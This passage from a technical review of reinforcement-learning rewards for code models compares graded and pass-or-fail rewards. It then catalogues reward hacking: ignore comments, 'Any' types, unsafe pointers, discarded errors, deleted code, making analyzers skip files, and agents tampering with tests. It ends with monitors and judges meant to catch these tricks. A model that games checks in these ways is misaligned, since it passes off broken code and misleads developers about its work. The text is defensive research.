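A scores higher by the plain share, but VeRPO gives the higher score to B, which has made progress on the hard part of the problem. With the exponential alone, A would still score higher, 13.5 to 10.85.

VeRPO turns these scores into an advantage for each turn and adds a second advantage based on whether the final program passes every test. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from LiveCodeBench and from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

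| Training reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail, standard GRPO | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Share of tests only | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Pass-or-fail, VeRPO's other settings | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Share of tests plus pass-or-fail | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Full VeRPO | 33.1 | 40.4 |

The full VeRPO method beat standard GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces, but about 3.1 of those points came from two changes unrelated to partial credit. VeRPO omits the division by the standard deviation and gives lower rewards to solutions that take more turns. With those changes in place, adding a reward for the unweighted share of tests passed gained about 1.1 points, and adding the weighted score instead gained 5.8.

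These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues less than they seem to. In both studies, a reward based only on the share of tests passed did not reliably beat a pass-or-fail reward. VeRPO's largest gains also came from tasks with several turns, where a partly correct program can be a step towards a correct one. With one turn, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, its average gain over GRPO was 1.3 points across six benchmarks, compared with 3.1 points with several turns.

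The weighting methods also differ. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, and the resulting model solved 40.4% of problems with one attempt, against 40.6% with the pass-or-fail reward. But they set the weights in advance using other models' results, whereas Wang and colleagues recalculated them for each group as the model learned. Li and colleagues also did not correct for the number of easy tests or add a separate reward for passing every test.

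VeRPO also gave the model more groups to learn from. With the pass-or-fail reward, all the scores within a group were identical in 60% to 70% of groups, compared with less than 25% for most of VeRPO's training. Wang and colleagues do not think this is enough to explain the gain, because a reward based simply on the share of tests passed also makes scores more varied but did worse than pass-or-fail on Codeforces.

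### From tests to diagnostics

Like the share of tests passed, a count of diagnostics lets GRPO learn from a group in which no program is clean. It should also produce the same kind of conflicting updates, and these may be worse because a general analyzer does not check whether the program does its task. Suppose one attempt at a sorting function uses a correct method but has two type errors, and another has only one style warning but returns the list unsorted. A count of diagnostics gives the second attempt a higher reward, even though the first is much closer to working.

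Partial scores may track real progress better when a program already works and only has warnings left to fix than when it still fails tests. The program that passed 84% of its tests needed a new method, whereas an unused import can be fixed by deleting one line. Many style and lint warnings can be fixed one at a time like this, so each fix brings the program closer to a clean report. Compiler error counts are a less suitable measure because one fault can cause many errors and hide others. Scores based on counts should therefore help most with lint warnings in programs that pass their tests, although no training run has tested this.

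The check used by Li and colleagues could test a reward based on the number of diagnostics without a full training run. It would treat a working program with a clean report as the correct solution, compute advantages from the diagnostic count, and apply one small update. If the update reliably made the clean program more likely, the count would be worth trying as a reward.

VeRPO's correction for easy tests is also useful for compiler and analyzer errors. Thirty errors from one missing import, like a large set of easy tests, can count for too much in the score simply because there are many of them. Giving each rule a fixed total weight would limit this. Giving more weight to rules that most programs break is riskier, because a rule that raises a false alarm on nearly every correct program would get the largest weight, and the model would learn to avoid correct code.

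Grading also matters only if enough programs have findings. Because GRPO ignores the size of the gap when a group has only two distinct scores, a count can make a difference only if at least two programs have findings. If all tasks are equally hard, this limits how many groups of 16 a count can affect:

| Programs with a clean report | Groups with at least two faulty programs |
|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
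| 90% | 49% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% |

Some tools report no problems in most programs even before training. When Sijwali and Saha tested three open models on programming-contest problems before training, between 96.3% and 99.7% of the programs had no security findings, though only 1.3% to 14.3% passed every test. Grading such programs by their number of security findings, instead of pass-or-fail, would change little. Fewer programs satisfy a type checker or a broad set of style rules, so grading has more room to help with those tools.

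### Starting with partial credit and ending without it

A training run can also use partial credit only at the start. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on synthetic programming puzzles that it rarely solved. For the first 100 steps, the reward depended on how many tests a program passed, and after that only on whether it passed them all. The model improved faster and more steadily than one trained on the pass-or-fail reward from the start, which sometimes got worse.

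Li and colleagues tried the same idea with 256 training steps using a graded reward, followed by 512 using a pass-or-fail reward, and found that the graded start made little difference to the final result. The model solved 40.6% of problems with one attempt, the same as when it was trained with the pass-or-fail reward throughout, and 57.8% with 16 attempts, compared with 57.6%.

The two studies' results probably differ because some models could already solve their problems more often than others. Partial credit can lead a model to its first complete solutions on puzzles it almost never solves, while a model that already solves a fair share of its problems can learn from a pass-or-fail reward alone. This explanation remains a guess because the studies also used different models and tasks.

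For diagnostics, the first stage could reward programs for reaching later compiler phases and having fewer errors. The second stage could require a clean report and passing tests, so that a model could no longer earn reward by replacing one warning with another or writing empty functions. A developer could switch each task to the second stage once some of its programs pass, instead of switching all tasks at a fixed training step.

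*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), which describes a small general-purpose model, used two stages differently. The first stage rewarded the share of tests passed. The second added a bonus for efficient algorithms, which a program could receive only if it passed every test. A bonus for fewer warnings could have the same condition, so that the model could not get it with broken code. Scores on LiveCodeBench rose during both stages, but without a run that used another schedule, the effect of the order is unknown.

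A gate can also be combined with partial credit from the start. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), an agent that changes an existing project gets credit for each requested behavior it adds, but only if everything that worked before still works. Meeting 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, but meeting all 12 scores zero if the agent breaks even one of 100 existing tests. An agent that fixes warnings could be scored on the number it removes, with the existing tests as the gate. However, a strict gate can bring back groups with identical scores, because every attempt in a group may break something and get zero.

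### Graded rewards from program verifiers

Several recent studies have trained code-writing models on graded verifier feedback, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports the largest gains. Its reward uses the verifier's explanations as well as its verdict, and a separate check for cheating takes priority over both. After training, the share of held-out tasks solved rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, which uses the Dafny verifier, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. The model also improved on three sets of verification problems it was not trained on, including one in a proof language that was also absent from its training.

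The paper reports that this reward outperformed the other training signals it compared, which supports detailed verifier feedback. However, the improvement over the starting model does not measure how much the grading contributed, because the whole system also includes a second model that specializes in proofs.

A rising graded reward is even weaker evidence. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, which reports a training run with partial credit, notes that a higher average reward could mean more verified programs, more programs that merely build, or more programs that change the problem to make it easier. A comparison of graded and pass-or-fail rewards therefore has to use the share of new tasks solved completely, which means the same thing under either reward.

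In *Re:Form* (2025), the model also wrote the specifications (the properties for Dafny to prove). When the reward depended only on whether verification succeeded, the success rate rose, but the specifications got worse because the model replaced properties that were hard to prove with trivial ones. Adding a reward for specification quality stopped the specifications from getting worse but slightly lowered the success rate. Partial credit for unfinished proofs would not have prevented this, because the trivial specifications already passed verification.

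## Removing the warning without removing the fault

As with the trivial specifications in *Re:Form*, a model can satisfy a compiler or static analyzer without improving the program. It can add an ignore comment, loosen a type or delete code, which may remove the diagnostic but leave the fault. Programmers routinely make the same edits, often for good reasons, so a reward that penalized all of them would also penalize good work.

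### Ignore comments and disabled rules

Most analyzers let a programmer suppress a diagnostic with a comment:

```python
total = 5 + "3"                  # before: mypy reports a type error
total = 5 + "3"  # type: ignore  # after: no report
```

Both versions crash, because Python cannot add a number to text. Other comments cover more than one line. In Python, `# mypy: ignore-errors` at the top of a file hides every type error in it, and in Rust, `#![allow(warnings)]` at the top of a program hides every warning. An agent that can edit a project's settings can also turn a rule off everywhere. However, no comment makes the Rust compiler accept a type error.

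A model earns a pass-or-fail reward only when the analyzer reports no warnings, whether the model repaired them or hid them. Hiding five warnings with a file-level comment takes no more work than hiding one. Suppose a model repairs each warning 60% of the time and adds a file-level comment in 2% of its attempts. With five warnings per program, 7.6% of attempts earn the reward through repairs and 2% through the comment, so about a fifth of the rewarded programs still contain the faults. With ten warnings, only 0.6% of attempts earn it through repairs, and that share rises to more than three-quarters.

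A count gives partial credit for incomplete repairs, but it still gives the file-level comment the highest possible score. It also rewards each single-line comment.

### Type escapes

A type escape makes a type checker accept a value without checking it. Python's `Any` is one example:

```python
def fee(price: str) -> float: return price * 0.1  # before: mypy reports a type error
def fee(price: Any) -> float: return price * 0.1  # after: no report
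```

Calling either version with the text "20" crashes the program. If many functions use the same value, declaring it as `Any` can remove many diagnostics at once. A reward based on the number of diagnostics increases with each one removed, while a pass-or-fail reward increases only if none remain.

A cast can be worse than a crash. In the opening Rust function, changing line 8 to `return i as usize;` removes the type error, but if `i` were −1, the cast would silently turn it into 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 on a 64-bit computer. The compiler's suggested fix would stop the program instead.

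Rust's `unsafe` blocks offer a way around the borrow checker:

```rust
let first = &items[0];              // before: the compiler rejects the next line
items.push(4);
println!("{}", first);

let first: *const i32 = &items[0];  // after: the code compiles
items.push(4);
println!("{}", unsafe { *first });
```

Adding an item can move the whole list to another place in memory, so `first` may then point to memory that the list no longer uses. The borrow checker still runs inside an `unsafe` block, but the block allows code to read through a raw pointer, which the checker does not track. Switching to a raw pointer therefore earns any reward for compiling if it removes the last error.

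### Discarded errors

A program can also satisfy a check by ignoring a failure explicitly:

```rust
save(&order);          // before: warning, unused `Result` that must be used
let _ = save(&order);  // after: no warning
```

`save` returns a value that shows whether it worked. Neither version uses that value, so a failed save goes unnoticed in both. The compiler itself suggests this edit so that programmers can mark that they are ignoring the result on purpose. A reward based on the compiler's report gives the edit the same credit as code that handles the failure.

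Python programs often discard errors with a handler that catches everything and does nothing. Rewards that rank failures by stage increase when such a handler stops a program from crashing, even if they don't use an analyzer. In CodeRL and SecureCodeRL, for example, the program moves up at least one reward level.

### Deleted code

Deletion works against every tool:

```cpp
return add_tax(price);  // before: error, `add_tax` was not declared
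return price;           // after: the code compiles
```

The empty programs that Yao and colleagues saw in early experiments with REAL are an extreme case. A small deletion like this one is harder to notice because the rest of the program still works. A pass-or-fail reward gives full credit if the deleted code caused the only error, and a reward based on the number of diagnostics also increases with each one that a larger deletion removes.

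### Crashed and skipped checks

Sometimes the easiest way to avoid a finding is to stop the tool from reading the file:

```python
subprocess.run(command, shell=True)  # before: Bandit reports a security risk
subprocess.run(command, shell=True   # after: Bandit cannot parse the file
```

The missing parenthesis breaks the program, but Bandit's list of findings is now empty, so every reward design based on findings gives the program the maximum reward. Bandit records the parsing failure in a separate list, and a script that reads only the findings will count the skipped file as clean. This may be why 11 programs that were not valid Python counted as secure in Sijwali and Saha's evaluation.

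A change that makes the checker skip code can also leave the program working. By default, mypy does not check the body of a function that has no type annotations, so removing the annotations can remove the error messages. A setup that also reports missing annotations, like the one in REAL, catches this. To handle crashes and timeouts, the reward procedure should treat a check as failed unless the tool finished and confirmed that it read the file.

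### What each design pays

Suppose a program has five low-severity warnings on five different lines. The table shows how much each edit raises the reward, with 0.5 per diagnostic for the change-based design. The number of warnings each edit hides is assumed for illustration.

| Edit | Warnings hidden | Pass-or-fail | Count | Severity-weighted | Line-level | Change-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
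| Ignore comment on one line | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.03 | no penalty on 1 line | +0.5 |
| Discarding one error value | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.03 | no penalty on 1 line | +0.5 |
| Deleting one function | 2 | 0 | +2 | +0.08 | no penalty on 2 lines | +1.0 |
| Declaring a shared value as `Any` | 3 | 0 | +3 | +0.17 | no penalty on 3 lines | +1.5 |
| Ignore comment for the whole file | 5 | +1 | +5 | +0.83 | no penalty on 5 lines | +2.5 |
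| Making the tool skip the file | 5 | +1 | +5 | +0.83 | no penalty on 5 lines | +2.5 |

Suppressing a warning with an ignore comment earns the model as much as fixing the fault, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer the fix. Potential-based shaping does not help either. It takes back the reward if the model later removes the comment, but the model has no reason to remove it.

The zeros in the pass-or-fail column also depend on the program having five warnings. If a program has only one, every edit in the table earns full credit. A model that already writes fairly clean code will often produce programs with only one warning.

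### C++ repairs that only had to compile

The clearest training evidence on deletion comes from compiler errors. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to repair C++ programs that do not compile. They collected error types from Microsoft's compiler documentation and had a language model write programs to trigger them. They kept a program only if the compiler's output matched the intended error, and filtered out errors specific to Microsoft's compiler.

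They considered successful compilation too weak as a reward because a model can get it by deleting the faulty code. Their reward therefore also uses a judge, a large language model that reads the original program, the compiler error and the repair. The judge puts each repair in one of four classes:

- A genuine fix corrects the error and keeps the program's original behavior.
- A trivial deletion removes the faulty code along with what it did.
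- An excessive modification changes more than the error required.
- An invalid fix leaves the error in place or adds new ones.

The reward is

```
0.5 if the judge calls the repair a genuine fix, otherwise 0
+ 0.5 if the judge calls it a genuine fix and it compiles
```

A fix earns a reward only if the judge approves it, so a deletion that compiles earns nothing. If approval and compilation were rewarded independently, the deletion would earn 0.5, as much as a genuine attempt that fails to compile.

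To validate the judge, Sun and colleagues had five experts classify 100 repairs and took the most common answer as correct. They measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each class equally. The judge scored 0.602, the experts scored 0.592 against one another, and the baseline for guessing was 0.25. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a single expert, but the experts often disagreed. Sun and colleagues give no separate score for spotting deletions, the class that matters most here.

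The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on eight sampled repairs per program. The table compares the trained model with other versions of the same model and with a much larger one.

| Model and training | Compiles | Genuine fix, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no training | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| 1.5B, supervised training on about 14,000 repairs | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| 1.5B, reward for compiling only | 97.0% | 0.9% |
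| 1.5B, judge's share of the reward 0.1 | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| 1.5B, judge's share 0.5 (full method) | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| 1.5B, judge's share 0.9 | 81.1% | 69.4% |
| 14B, no training | 78.3% | 71.1% |

When the reward covered only compilation, the model's code compiled more often than that of any other model in the paper, including one with 70 billion parameters. But 96% of its successful compilations came from deleting code, and almost none of its repairs were genuine. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a compile-only reward did much less damage. A likely reason is that a repair task gives the model a broken program and a message that points to the code to delete.

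The full method raised both rates by 18 to 21 percentage points and brought the small model close to the 14B model. A 0.5B model also improved, from 32.8% to 58.2% genuine fixes. However, the judge that determined the rate of genuine fixes also supplied the training reward, so a model that learned to mislead the judge would also score well on this measure. The compiler's result does not depend on the judge, but it does not detect deletions.

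The run with a judge's share of 0.1 made the model worse on both measures than no training did. Sun and colleagues do not explain this result, and they report no repeated runs. Their results are strong evidence for adding a judge to a compile reward, but do not show that a gate works better than a sum, because they did not train with an ungated sum of the two scores.

### Shortcuts taken by coding agents

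An agent that works in a whole project has more ways to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, measured the shortcuts taken by a model that repairs software projects and earns a reward when the tests pass. The shortcuts included looking up the published fix, changing the tests and tampering with the scripts that run them. None of these involved compilers or linters, but the incentive is the same as for hiding a warning, because the model can earn the reward without fixing the fault.

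The team found that the model succeeded in 60.0% of attempts overall, 72.3% of those that retrieved an existing solution, and 47.3% of those that tampered with the tests. The team had already removed some leaks from the environment, which may have made several shortcuts less useful. Agents may also tamper with tests more often on hard tasks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of each shortcut. Still, a developer could run the same comparison for ignore comments and type escapes. If attempts that contain them receive clearly higher rewards than attempts overall, the model may be learning from the reward to use them.

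The team then added a monitor to training. It checks the agent's commands, network access and edits against a list of suspicious patterns and penalizes matching attempts. During training, another agent reviews recent attempts and adds new shortcuts to the list. These are the average results on three benchmarks of software repair:

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
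| Passes the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passes the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, even though honest success rose by 20. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. As with the C++ judge, the tool that penalized shortcuts in training also measured them afterward, so shortcuts missing from the tool's list would count as honest work.

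### Code from deployed models

Code from deployed models shows which problems reach real projects, but not whether a training reward caused them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analyzed AI-generated code in public projects. The study covered 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes), according to *Silent Technical Debt in AI-Generated Code* (2026), a blog post about it. The most common problem was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, or about one for every seven commits.

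A broad handler catches every kind of error, but it may log the error or pass it on instead of discarding it, so fewer of these cases, perhaps far fewer, swallow errors. The post also reports that AI tools fixed slightly more code smells (signs of poor design or style) than they introduced, but introduced 1.5 times as many correctness problems as they fixed. About 23% of all the problems they introduced were still in the latest version of the code.

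Coding agents also seem to use type escapes more than people do. In TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, they more often write `any` and use constructs that ignore type checks. But people also use `any` regularly, about once per 100 lines in the 305 TypeScript projects studied in *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022). Projects with more `any` had slightly more code smells, but `any` use had no significant link with the share of commits that fixed bugs.

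Suppressing an error can be the right choice. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a system that adds types to old JavaScript projects. When its agents cannot remove an error without changing what the program does, they insert a suppression comment, and if the error is a real bug, the comment marks it for a person to review. A high number of suppression comments therefore doesn't prove that a model is cheating, but it is a reason to read them.

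### Protecting the check itself

The defense that takes the least computing time, almost none, is to keep the tool's version and settings where the model cannot change them. In Rust, setting a lint to `forbid` also turns any attempt to allow it into a compile error. Exceptions that a project needs then stop working unless the developer adds them by hand. A fixed version also keeps the same blind spots throughout training, which gives the model time to find them. The Qwen Team's monitor had to change during training for this reason. A developer could likewise update an analyzer's rules between training stages and compare scores only within a stage.

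Even when the analyzer's settings are fixed, the model can suppress warnings with comments in the code. A reward procedure can remove the ignore comments that the model added and run the analyzer again, but the model must then change correct code to clear a false positive. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) gives an example in which an analyzer reports that a class never uses its private field `enchantName`. The rule's documentation says to remove the field, but doing so breaks the program. Stripping the ignore comment would therefore penalize the correct program and give the broken one a clean report. *CodeCureAgent* classifies each warning as true or false, then repairs the true ones and suppresses the false ones.

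That leaves the problem of trusting the classification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) argues that a language model's explanation cannot establish that an error is impossible. Its system, EVIDENT, uses the language model to find the relevant code and build a small test environment around it. EVIDENT drops the warning only if this environment passes validation and a sound analyzer, Frama-C/Eva, rules out the reported error there. EVIDENT found a confirmed vulnerability that both model-based filtering and manual review had missed.

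A training setup could accept an ignore comment only with such evidence. That would preserve legitimate suppressions, but building and checking an environment for every comment could be too slow for a run that scores thousands of programs. This method would also cover only errors that the sound analyzer can rule out.

Another option is to evaluate the trained model with a second analyzer that was not used in the reward. If findings from the first tool fall but those from the second do not, the model has probably learned to avoid the first tool's warnings instead of writing better code. Kadam's evaluation found a similar gap between analyzer findings and security tests.

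The second analyzer has to catch faults that the first one misses. Pyright, for example, checks functions without annotations by default, so it can find errors that mypy skips. But `# type: ignore` works in both, and `Any` satisfies both. Two tools can also share false positives. Adding the second tool to the reward would stop it from being an independent check, because the model would learn to satisfy it too.

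### Tests as a gate or as part of a sum

Tests catch some changes that analyzers miss, but how much they help depends on how the reward combines the two. The table compares three ways to do this for the program with five low-severity warnings:

- The weighted sum is half the share of tests passed plus half the severity-weighted score.
- The strict gate gives the severity-weighted score if every test passes, and 0 otherwise.
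- The gate with test credit gives half the share of tests passed. If every test passes, it adds half the severity-weighted score.

| Program | Tests passed | Weighted sum | Strict gate | Gate with test credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings repaired | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All warnings hidden by a comment | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five warnings left | 100% | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Function with all the warnings deleted | 80% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
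| Empty program | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum again scores clean but broken code above a working program with minor warnings, while both gates score the working program higher. The strict gate can give every program in a rollout group a reward of zero. Giving credit for individual tests makes this less likely, and a clean report still adds no reward until the program works.

None of the three can distinguish a repair from an ignore comment, because the comment does not change what the program does. A gate therefore works best when added ignore comments are also removed. Even then, type escapes and discarded errors get through if no test triggers the fault. Writing tests for rare inputs takes a lot of work, and a wrong test would deny correct programs any reward.

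For some repairs, a developer can check behavior without tests. After each edit, *AgenticTyper* converts the TypeScript code to plain JavaScript, which has no type annotations, and compares the result with the original. Any difference means the edit may have changed what the program does. The comparison would expose deleted code and swallowed errors, but not added `any` types or ignore comments. It also suits only tasks where behavior should stay the same, since a real bug fix would change the JavaScript too.

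### How far to trust a model judge

A model judge can recognize a deletion or a swallowed error that no test covers. But it makes mistakes, and it takes a lot of compute because it has to read every program in the rollout group. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test set that measures how well models detect cheating.

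TRACE contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, of which 249 are honest and the rest contain cheating. A language model wrote them, and three software engineers checked them. The cheating falls into 54 categories. The categories closest to hiding diagnostics are wrapping test code so that it ignores failures and adding elaborate type annotations only to make the code look better. None covers ignore comments for linters. Because the examples are artificial, TRACE measures how well judges detect cheating, not how often agents cheat.

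The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it compared several. F1 falls both when a judge misses cheating and when it flags an agent that did not cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations when it read single conversations, but it missed most of the cheating. Deshpande and colleagues tested models available in January 2026, so newer ones may do better.

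Judges did better when they could compare conversations, which is useful for GRPO because the judge could read a whole rollout group together. But they were better at identifying the kind of cheating when 90% of the conversations were honest than when 25% were. A judge that reads whole groups may therefore get worse as a shortcut spreads during training, which is when the developer most needs it.

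Models did much better at spotting changes to tests than at spotting code that meets the stated requirements but defeats their purpose. They tended to excuse cheating when the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about its shortcut. An ignore comment with a confident explanation might mislead a judge in the same way. Removing comments before the judge reads the code would reduce that risk, but would also remove honest explanations of why a warning is false.

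Training can make such weaknesses worse. When the Qwen Team used a judge that scored web pages from screenshots and source code, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that scored how the pages behaved in a browser avoided this. Running repaired code could similarly give the judge evidence that is harder to fake than a plausible explanation.

### Which defenses have training evidence

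Of these defenses, only tests, a judge and a monitor have results from training runs described here:

| Defense | Works against | Does not work against | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version and settings | disabled rules | changes within the code | no comparison |
| Removing added ignore comments | ignore comments | type escapes, discarded errors, deletion | no comparison |
| Tests | deletion of tested code, invalid files | ignore comments, untested faults | REAL, as part of a sum; Kadam, as a gate |
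| Second analyzer | faults that only the first tool misses | faults that both miss | no comparison |
| Model judge | deletion | whatever the judge overlooks | *CCrepairBench* |
| Monitor of the agent's actions | known shortcuts | shortcuts not on its list | *The Verification Horizon* |

The evidence for the judge and the monitor would be stronger if people had also checked the trained models' work. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) describes a suitable method. It compares Pylint and Bandit messages before and after each commit and counts a message as removed if it no longer appears. Because an ignore comment or a deletion can also count as a removal, two of the researchers read 100 cases from the commits with the most removals, comparing each message with the old code and the change. Reading 100 repairs from before and after a training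 run in the same way would show whether the model had learned to fix faults or to hide them.
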